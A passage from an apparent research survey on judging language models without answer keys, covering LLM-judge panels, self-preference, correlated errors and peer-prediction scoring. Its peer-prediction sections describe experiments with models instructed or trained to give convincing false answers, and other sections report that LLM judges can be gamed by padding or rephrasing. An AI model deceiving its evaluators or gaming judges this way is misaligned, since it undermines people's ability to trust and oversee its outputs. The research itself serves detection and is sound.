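A judge with high discrimination reliably prefers the higher-scoring model even when the gap is small, while a judge with discrimination near zero chooses almost at random. In one of the experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a discrimination of 3.51 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had 0.046. If two models' quality scores differ by 0.5, then under the formula the first judge would prefer the higher-scoring model 85% of the time and the second would prefer it 51% of the time.

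The method finds the quality scores and discrimination parameters that make the observed verdicts most probable. Reversing the sign of every score and every parameter would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the method assumes that every judge's discrimination parameter is positive. This is similar to assuming that most models beat chance on yes/no questions.

Xu and colleagues proved that the estimates converge on the true values as comparisons accumulate, provided their statistical model is correct. In their simulations, ignoring differences between judges biased the scores, and more data only shrank the error margins around them, so wrong rankings looked more certain.

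Ten LLM judges ranked 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, most of them from 2023. With the judges weighted, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. Three swaps of neighbouring models would produce a correlation of 0.9955. Weighting the judges also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its score was only 0.003 above Claude 1's, with error margins of about 0.21 on each, so the two were effectively tied.

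*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) applies the same idea to ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5. It estimates how sharply each judge's ratings separate good items from bad ones, and how lenient the judge is. It does this separately for qualities such as coherence and relevance, because a judge can be reliable on one and poor on another. It also estimates how these qualities are related. For example, if incoherent summaries tend to be less relevant, coherence ratings help to estimate relevance.

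Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from a pool of ten models and compared their combined ratings with human ones. AGORA had the highest correlation of all the methods tested on the full datasets, but its gains over a plain average were small. The correlation rose from 0.543 to 0.568 on news summaries, from 0.703 to 0.729 on dialogue, and from 0.434 to 0.439 on translations. On summaries, dropping the judge that agreed least with the others gave 0.562.

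The table compares the main results. AGORA's correlation is lower partly because it ranks individual texts, while the other methods rank models, which averages out much of the noise across many answers.

| Method | What it ranked | Human standard | Result | Without learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRD | 5 models | Raters' preferences | Same order | Same order |
| PiCO | 15 models | Chatbot Arena votes | 12 of 105 pairs reversed | 24 of 105 pairs reversed |
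| UPME | 6 models | MMStar scores | Pearson correlation 0.944 | 0.725 |
| Judge-aware ranking | 20 models | Chatbot Arena votes | Spearman correlation 0.9955 | 0.9699 |
| AGORA | 1,600 summaries | Expert ratings | Spearman correlation 0.568 | 0.543 |

Judge-aware ranking and AGORA both assume that the judges' errors are independent, given the true quality of what they rate. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work and warn that discrimination does not measure correctness. For example, if most judges overrate long answers, the judge whose ratings track length most closely may get the most weight.

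Ahn found that AGORA still beat the plain average in 96% of panels that included two judges from the same family. But shared errors also affect the plain average, so beating it does not show that those errors are harmless. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias common to all the judges.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges agree with each other because they recognise what people value. Five LLM judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) and three people rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

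| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | One judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On linguistic acceptability, model judges agreed with one another as much as people did. If both groups were responding to the same quality with independent errors, a judge and a person should also have correlated at about 0.36. The actual correlation was 0.207, so the judges must share something that people do not, or people must share something that the judges do not. The shortfall was smaller for task quality, which means meeting requirements that a rater can verify. On that measure, judge–human agreement reached 88% of the level between people.

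Mukherjee and colleagues treated each set of ratings as an arrow, with the angle between two arrows showing how well the ratings correlate. They used these angles to test whether a larger panel of judges helps, comparing both the panel's average rating and a third person's rating with the average of two people. For linguistic acceptability, the correlations with the two people's average were 0.25 for a typical single judge, 0.38 for all five judges and 0.43 for the third person.

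A panel can therefore come fairly close to one human rater, but adding judges helps only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that an unlimited panel of similar judges would reach about 0.40. The observed agreement between people implies that the average of a large group of them would reach about 0.73, if their errors are independent. On task quality, just two judges matched the two-person average better than the third person did. Task quality was the only verifiable quality in the study, so the contrast between verifiable and subjective qualities needs more testing.

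*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a possible example of something that judges share with other models but not with people. The 25 models answered questionnaires about their own behaviour, then replied to ordinary prompts. Human raters and three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on five traits. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human raters'.

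The pattern remained after Contreras adjusted for length and formatting. This may be because training gives models a common idea of a good assistant, which they apply when describing themselves and when judging others. But the evidence is weak. The difference appeared on only one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.04 and no correction for multiple tests. Five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 23% of the time. On the same trait, judges and people still agreed fairly well, at 0.59.

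How strictly a model scores can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six judge models score the same software-development work on 55 tasks, with prompts in eight languages. They ranked the judges by the scores each one gave, and 7 of the 15 pairs of judges changed order between languages. GPT-4o's scores averaged 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11 points lower in Spanish.

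Mahmood and colleagues correct for a judge's bias in particular languages without using human labels. Suppose a judge's overall average is 60, the average of all judges in Spanish is 50, and the average across all judges and languages is 55. The judge's expected average in Spanish is then 60 + 50 − 55 = 55. If its actual average is 35, the method adds 20 points to its Spanish scores. On a separate set of 1,500 items in each of seven languages, the correction raised the judges' agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. The method can't correct a bias that all the judges share. If every judge underrates Swahili answers by five points, the expected Swahili averages also fall by five points.

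A judge's rankings of models may also vary by language. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) found unstable rankings in Finno-Ugric languages with GPT-5 mini as the judge. The study could not fully separate changes in the judge from changes in how well the models wrote each language.

### Judges that favour their own or related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, and family preference is its tendency to favour text from related models. Ning and colleagues measured self-preference with a "preference gap". If model A judges that it beats model B on 70% of questions, and B judges that A wins on 50%, the gap is 20 points. The gap does not show which model is biased, because A may be overrating itself or B may be underrating A.

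Human ratings can help show whether a model used as a judge favours its own answers or those of related models. When GPT-4 was the only judge in Li and colleagues' experiment, it rated itself 46 Elo points higher than people did. In another test, GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-3's answers to human-written ones 72.5% of the time, compared with 58.7% for human raters. GPT-4 did so 55.5% of the time, less often than the human raters, so not every model favours others from the same developer.

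More recent measurements found small effects or none:

- *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to judge 27 models' explanations of personality in videos, then repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4o mini modestly inflated the scores of GPT models, but its ranking had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the other judges' rankings, and the top three models were the same.
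- In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on the direction of 12 of 13 effects in text written by GPT-4o. However, each effect was a difference between two ways of prompting the same model, so a constant bonus for its own text would cancel out.
- Mukherjee and colleagues found no detectable family preference in judges' ratings of health answers, but only two of the three models that wrote the answers also served as judges.

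Li and colleagues got worse results when they gave each model's reviews of its own answers zero weight. One possible reason is that this rule removes the best reviewer from every comparison that involves the best contestant.

Excluding only the model being evaluated also leaves related models on the panel. UPME never assigns a model to review its own answers, but Zhang and colleagues still attributed 129 wrong verdicts to self-preference, down from 226 with ordinary peer review. In their example, GPT-4o mini wrongly preferred an answer from GPT-4o.

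Excluding every model from the same developer removes that kind of favouritism, but not preferences that models from different developers share. Contreras used this rule, and the judges' ratings of responsiveness still followed the models' self-descriptions. Among the judges that Mukherjee and colleagues tested on health answers, the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Under this rule, different panels also grade different contestants, so a model can gain or lose because the judge excluded from its panel is unusually strict or lenient. The tester can reduce this problem by adjusting for each judge's leniency, or by asking for pairwise comparisons and excluding judges from either contestant's developer.

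### When people are a poor standard

People disagree with one another, so a mismatch with human ratings does not by itself show that the models are wrong. In Contreras's study, people agreed only modestly on single replies, and even their averaged ratings were noisy. Because of this noise, even a perfectly accurate measure could be expected to correlate with the averaged ratings at no more than about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The average correlation of 0.51 between judges and people is therefore closer to the maximum than it looks.

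Noise in human ratings can also exaggerate differences between judges and people. The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, against 0.44 for people's ratings. Most of this difference may come from noise rather than from judges simply rewarding or penalising length. The human verbosity ratings were among the least reliable, and correcting for that raises their correlation with word count to about 0.79.

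Answers written or collected by people can also be wrong. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* looked at questions on which judges disagreed. One reference answer was plainly an extraction error, and the answer to another question depended on when it was asked. A judge that rejected the faulty reference would have looked unreliable.

Like LLM judges, people can share a bias that averaging does not remove. For example, if they can't check the facts, they may all prefer a confident, well-written but false answer to a correct but clumsy one. An LLM judge that detected the error would then agree with people less than one that missed it.

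Different groups of people can also rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues' raters preferred Vicuna-13B to GPT-3.5. GPT-4, as the only judge, ranked GPT-3.5 narrowly ahead, which counted as a mistake because it disagreed with the raters. But Chatbot Arena's voters also preferred GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, against Vicuna's 52.1%. The raters may have valued something that MMLU does not measure, such as tone, or they may have missed factual errors. A tester could find out which by checking the facts in the answers, but not by collecting more preferences from the same raters.

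## Scoring a model by how well its answers predict other models' answers

Most of the methods described so far reward a model for agreeing with other models, so they penalize a model that is the only one to answer correctly. Peer prediction instead scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other participants' answers. Economists devised it to get honest reports from people when nobody could check what they said, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

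### Paying for prediction instead of agreement

The name "peer prediction" comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), which looks at how to pay people for honest product reviews. Paying buyers when their rating matches the next buyer's can reward lying, because a buyer who has a bad experience with a popular seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, and so expects to earn more by giving a good rating.

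In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. After a bad experience, a buyer should conclude that the quality is probably low, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A buyer paid for matching the next buyer's report would therefore report a good experience.

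Miller and colleagues instead pay each buyer according to how well their report predicts the next buyer's rating. The website uses the report to calculate the probability of each rating the next buyer might give, then bases the payment on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual rating. If the buyer reports a bad experience, the website forecasts a 54% chance that the next rating will be good. If the buyer reports a good one, the forecast is 71%. A buyer who had a bad experience believes the 54% forecast is right, and so expects a score of −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.75 for lying. Telling the truth scores higher because the expected logarithmic score is highest when the forecast matches the buyer's own belief.

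The scheme has two weaknesses. A buyer does best by reporting honestly only if the next buyer is honest too, and the website must know the 85% and 45% figures in advance.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the second weakness by asking respondents to predict how others would answer, as well as to answer themselves. The method rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. If they predict that 15% will choose A and 30% do, A scores well, even though 70% chose B. People with a minority view can still expect to score best by reporting it. Holding the view is evidence that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

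Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up, and the scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize them.

### Source, target and expert

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) designed a version for three people answering a single question. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) extended it to larger groups and applied it to language models.

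In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues explained the intuition with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? The correct answer is 4, although the obvious answer is 3. The puzzle appeared in 1982 on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and the test's answer was wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4.

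A tester could therefore ask each participant to predict the others' answers and treat good predictions as a sign of expertise. But if participants also gain from being hard to predict, they can predict honestly and answer the question itself at random. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by asking only for answers and having a separate model, the expert, turn them into predictions:

1. Every participant answers the question.
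2. The tester picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. The expert assigns a probability to the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it.
4. The source's score is log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).
5. The tester repeats this for every pair of participants, in both directions, and with every expert. A participant's final score is its average as a source.

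The expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how the target tends to respond. The system then records the probability the expert gives to each successive piece of the target's actual text, including its reasoning. The expert doesn't judge whether either participant's answer is right.

The table shows how the score works, using natural logarithms.

| Source's answer | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
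|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Misleading | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| Same as the target's, but obvious | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The last row shows how this score differs from one that rewards agreement. The source and target agree, but the source scores close to zero because the expert already expected the target's answer. A source can also score well while disagreeing with the target. If the target usually gets trick questions wrong, a source that explains the trick can help the expert predict the target's mistake.

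### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, which closely follows Schoenebeck and Yu's, assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that before seeing any answers, they have the same beliefs about which answers are likely and how one participant's answer relates to another's. Under this assumption, nobody can expect to gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

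The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one answer helps predict another. When everyone is honest, a source's average score equals the mutual information between its answers and the targets' answers. A source cannot increase this information by distorting its answers or leaving something out, so doing either cannot raise its average score.

However, some distortions lose no information. If every participant swapped yes and no, and the experts knew it, the average scores would be the same as if everyone were honest. Honesty is therefore one of the highest-scoring equilibria, but not necessarily the only one.

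"Honest" here means that a participant reports its own belief, which may be false. A model that believes the circle rotates three times is being honest when it answers 3.

The theorem also doesn't show that a more accurate model will outscore a less accurate one. It only compares the scores the same participant would get for different answers. With only two participants and a perfectly consistent expert, the scores would always tie. By Bayes' rule, if seeing the first answer makes the second 1.6 times as likely, seeing the second makes the first 1.6 times as likely. Language models' probabilities are rarely that consistent, so two participants can get different scores in practice.

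The second theorem allows participants and experts to have different priors, as long as the priors are drawn independently from one population and do not differ too much. With enough participants and experts, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount by being dishonest.

The theorem can require a very large number of participants and experts. Suppose that participants and experts always give each of four options at least a 1% chance, whatever other answers they have seen. In the worst case, the theorem's formula then requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts to keep the gain from dishonesty below 0.1 with 95% probability. Free text requires even more because it allows far more possible answers. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its success,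 which is instead evidence about how the method works in practice.

### Tests on language models

The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions to require free-form answers and used the answer keys only to check the results.

The first experiment tested whether peer prediction scores could make a dishonest model truthful again. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, one of them under instructions to deceive. SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth their size, was the expert. Qiu and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better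 than the same training with scores from an LLM judge, even when the judge was Mistral 7B, which is about 50 times as large as SmolLM-135M.

A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B or Gemma 2 27B, some prompted to be honest and others to give convincing false answers. LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked well when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert, and it tended to improve as the difference in size grew.

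Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the target's answer alone, so the source's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the testimony, so an honest source helps a lot and a deceptive one hurts a lot.

The pattern was less regular in direct comparisons between an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. With Qwen2.5 7B as the participant, the honest copy scored higher on 78.5% of questions when SmolLM-360M was the expert, but on only 44.3% when Qwen2.5 3B was. The highest rate, 80.6%, came from a 7B expert with 1.5B participants, although the recommended arrangement is an expert smaller than the participants.

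Detecting deception also differs from detecting mistakes. The next table shows how well each method's scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct. The participants were three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
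| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than LLM judges with the three smallest models and worse with the three largest. With a 7B expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues say the correlations between scores and correctness are low partly because the scores are continuous and correctness is yes-or-no. But if half the answers were right and the scores followed a bell curve, a score that separated right from wrong perfectly would still have a correlation of about 0.8.

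Averaging over many questions gave better results. With Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, larger models generally scored higher. When each model's scores were averaged within each domain, their correlation with accuracy was 0.50 overall. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

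Because results depend so much on the expert, Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best one, which requires some ground truth.

### Shared misconceptions and private knowledge

Two models with the same misconception can predict each other's answers well. Suppose models 1 and 2 make the same unusual mistake, and seeing either one's answer raises the expert's probability for the other's from 0.5 to 0.8. Model 3 is right, but seeing its answer doesn't change the expert's probabilities for the other two models' answers, and seeing theirs doesn't change the probability for model 3's. Models 1 and 2 then each get an average score of about 0.24 and model 3 gets zero, so the only correct model ranks last.

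The problem is smaller when the expert already gives the common wrong answer a high probability. If that probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the gain is only 0.05. Peer prediction therefore protects somewhat against well-known misconceptions, but less against unexpected errors that models share because they learned from the same data.

Qiu and colleagues considered whether their method simply rewards similarity to an honest majority. They repeated the deception tests with models from different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. They also tested MisleadLM, which had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback rather than through instructions to lie. The trends were similar each time. But most of the deceptive models in these tests were inventing falsehoods on request and could easily have invented different ones, whereas models that share a misconception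 give the same false answer.

In some tests, the scores still depended on how many participants were deceptive. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, deceptive copies outscored honest ones when they made up at least half of the group. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest copies did better in an evenly split group, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

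An answer also earns nothing for information that no other participant has. If one model finds a new proof and the others have no related ideas, the proof does not help the expert predict their answers. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues proposed making the group larger and more diverse, so that no model could be sure it was the only one to know something. They suggested the same for collusion, but described both as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

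### When cheap signals pay better than effort

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) raised a more general objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Students who grade one another's essays can judge quality by reading carefully, but they can also notice an essay's length or formatting at a glance. If they all base their grades on length, their grades will predict one another very well.

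Suppose half of the essays are long, and every student grading them passes the long ones and fails the short ones. An expert that has learned this pattern raises the probability it assigns to the grade another student gives from 0.5 to 1, so each student gains 0.69 per essay. Students who read carefully, pass half of the essays and agree 80% of the time gain only 0.19 per essay on average, and they also have to read the essays.

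Gao and colleagues proved that no mechanism based only on participants' reports can rule this out in every setting, unless it is given the distribution of the useful signals in advance. From the reports alone, it cannot distinguish those that reflect quality from those that reflect something irrelevant. Earlier proofs that honest reporting is the best strategy assumed that each participant has only one piece of information about each item. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem similarly assumes that each participant has a single private answer.

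For language models, the easily produced signals might be stock phrases or a standard way of laying out an argument. The risk is greatest when developers train several models together on the score, because training could reinforce any signal that makes the models' answers easier to predict from one another. Qiu and colleagues did not test this in their training experiment, because they trained one model at a time on a fixed set of scored answers.

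Gao and colleagues propose instead that a trusted grader check a random sample of essays. Students earn a reward for matching the trusted grade on checked essays and a fixed amount on the rest. If careful reading earns a student 10 extra points on a checked essay and takes effort equivalent to one point, checking 10% of essays is enough to make careful reading worthwhile, whatever the other students do.

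Gao and colleagues proved that, for the mechanisms they examined, adding peer prediction for the unchecked essays never reduces the number of checks needed to make honest effort the equilibrium that rewards everyone most. Without peer prediction, the checks only have to make honest effort worthwhile for each student individually. With it, they also have to outweigh the reward for joining the others in grading by length.

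According to Gao and colleagues' review, people reported truthfully in some experiments but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

### GEM and other mutual-information scores

Testers can use the same kind of score to compare a model's answers with human ones. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) does this with GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. GEM scores a review of a scientific paper by how much the review raises the probability a language model assigns to another reviewer's report on the same paper. The other report doesn't have to be especially good.

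One review can help predict another for trivial reasons, such as a similar writing style. GEM therefore first uses GPT-4o to rewrite both in a standard form. A variant, GEM-S, also shows the language model the paper's abstract before it makes either prediction, so that repeating the abstract doesn't raise a review's score.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues tested the scores on about 180 student reviews of class projects. An instructor had graded the reviews. The correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o as a judge. Without the rewriting step, GEM's correlation was 0.30.

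In a test on reviews of 300 conference papers, GPT-4o's scores were easier to manipulate than those of GEM and GEM-S. GPT-4o gave reviews higher scores when the researchers added meaningless sentences or had a model rephrase the text. It also scored made-up reviews based only on the abstract higher than real ones. GEM and GEM-S scored the made-up reviews lower, and their scores did not rise significantly after the other changes.

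A model can earn a high score for different things, depending on what the tester filters out. Several large models beat human reviewers on GEM, and also on GEM-S with the abstract filtered out. When the researchers also filtered out the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors stated, the human reviewers scored highest. The models may have scored well on the first two tests by repeating the authors' points, which human reviewers often leave out.

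Robertson and Koyejo (2025) proposed a related score, TVD-MI, in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. It is based on total variation distance, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An LLM compares a response with a matching one and an unrelated one, judging each time whether the two describe the same item. The response scores well if the LLM links it to the matching one but not the unrelated one. In tests where participants tried to game the scores, TVD-MI reached an AUC of 0.70–0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while other methods could fall towards chance.

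*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores with four LLM judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini. It also introduces a version of TVD-MI that splits the reference text into separate statements and checks whether the response supports each one. The table shows correlations with human ratings on two datasets, then results from two kinds of test on seven datasets. In the first, the researchers made a text worse and counted how often its score failed to fall significantly. In the second, they changed a text without adding useful information and counted how often its score rose significantly.

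| Method | Correlation, student reviews | Correlation, summaries | Failed to penalize worse text (of 37) | Rewarded manipulation (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four LLM judges | 0.53–0.63 | 0.40–0.48 | 4–10 | 18–26 |
| GEM | 0.48 | 0.14 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI, whole texts | 0.04 | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI, separate statements | 0.47 | 0.21 | 3 | 0 |

The judges matched human ratings best but were the easiest to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewarded manipulation in 20 of the 30 tests when used as a judge, but in none when it supplied the yes-or-no answers for TVD-MI.

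A score of zero in the last column can be misleading, because a method that gave random scores would also pass almost every manipulation test. This may partly explain the result for TVD-MI on whole texts, which often failed to detect when a text got worse. The statement version passed both kinds of test. However, Xu, Lu and colleagues used a fixed list of manipulations, and a model trained to maximize the score might find others.

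These results also only partly test evaluation without ground truth, because only two of the seven datasets used other participants' reports as references. The other five used trusted reference texts. The participants' reports also came from people rather than models. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that if every reference review came from GPT-4o, GEM might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

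## How often models make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes weaken every method described so far. To find out how common such mistakes are, researchers use questions with known answers.

### Three measures of shared error

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four questions. In fact, both are wrong on ten, and on six of those they choose the same wrong option. Three measures describe this overlap:

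- **Agreement when both err** is the share of jointly missed questions on which the models give the same wrong answer. Here it is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time.
- **Error correlation** compares the models' right-or-wrong records. They are both wrong on 10% of questions instead of the expected 4%. The excess is 6 points out of a possible 16, so the correlation is 0.375.
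- **Accuracy-adjusted agreement** compares how often the models give the same answer, right or wrong, with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. These two agree on 76% of questions (70 right and 6 wrong), against 65.3% for independent models. That is 10.7 of the 34.7 points available above chance, or 0.31.

The measures can give different impressions of how similar two models' mistakes are. If the models had chosen the same wrong option on all ten questions they both missed, the first measure would rise to 100% and the third to 0.42, but the error correlation would stay at 0.375 because it depends only on whether each model was wrong, not on what it answered. Two models with independent errors could also choose the same wrong option on all four questions they both miss, which would give 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, the error correlation. A tester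 who uses one model's answers as pseudo-labels marks the other correct by mistake only when both give the same wrong answer, which happens on 6% of questions in the original example.

### Accurate models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on HELM, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, against 13% by chance.

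These chance rates hold only if models are equally likely to pick each wrong option. Question writers try to make wrong options plausible, so two unrelated models might still pick the same one. That can't explain why some pairs agree much more than others on the same questions. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

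The next table shows how much various characteristics added to agreement when both models were wrong, holding the other measured characteristics constant. The last row combines the effects of each model's accuracy.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

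On HELM, high accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer for how often models made the same mistakes. Choosing models from different companies removes only part of this overlap, and choosing each company's most accurate model may add some back.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which adjusts for accuracy. CAPA works like the third measure above but uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, similarity rose with accuracy. Since CAPA already accounts for agreement on correct answers, the rise suggests that more accurate models make more similar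 errors.

The cause is uncertain. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute, because two accurate models that both give the true answer to a mislabeled question would appear to share an error. If 3% of a benchmark's listed answers are wrong, those questions can account for at most 6% of the errors of a model marked wrong on half the questions, but up to 30% for a model marked wrong on a tenth.

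### Nine judges, about two votes

The value of a panel of LLM judges depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three datasets. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. The ground truth for each item was the majority choice of 100 human labellers.

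Averaging several verdicts reduces random error, but less so when the errors are correlated. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This is the effective number of votes. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

As the panel grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Five judges provide about 1.95 votes, and the last four together add less than a quarter of a vote.

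The table adds a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel beat its best judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. However, a tester needs an answer key to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so using the panel would, on average, have been better than picking a judge at random.

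The effective number of votes measures how much the panel gains from having several members, not how accurate it is. The panel had its fewest effective votes on RewardBench, where it was most accurate. A panel of excellent but nearly identical judges would gain almost nothing from its extra members.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

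Kohli also simulated a panel whose members kept their own error patterns but voted independently. The simulated panel was right on about 94% of MNLI items, 22 points more than the real panel. Item difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so items that are easy for people and hard for models could account for some of the rest.

Judges from different model families still made correlated errors. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Dawid and Skene's method, which weights judges by their estimated error rates, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the simple majority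 vote.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets. The comparison with models favours people, because the ground truth is the majority view of the same annotators. If most of them misread a sentence, their misreading counts as the correct answer, and a model that reads the sentence correctly is marked wrong.

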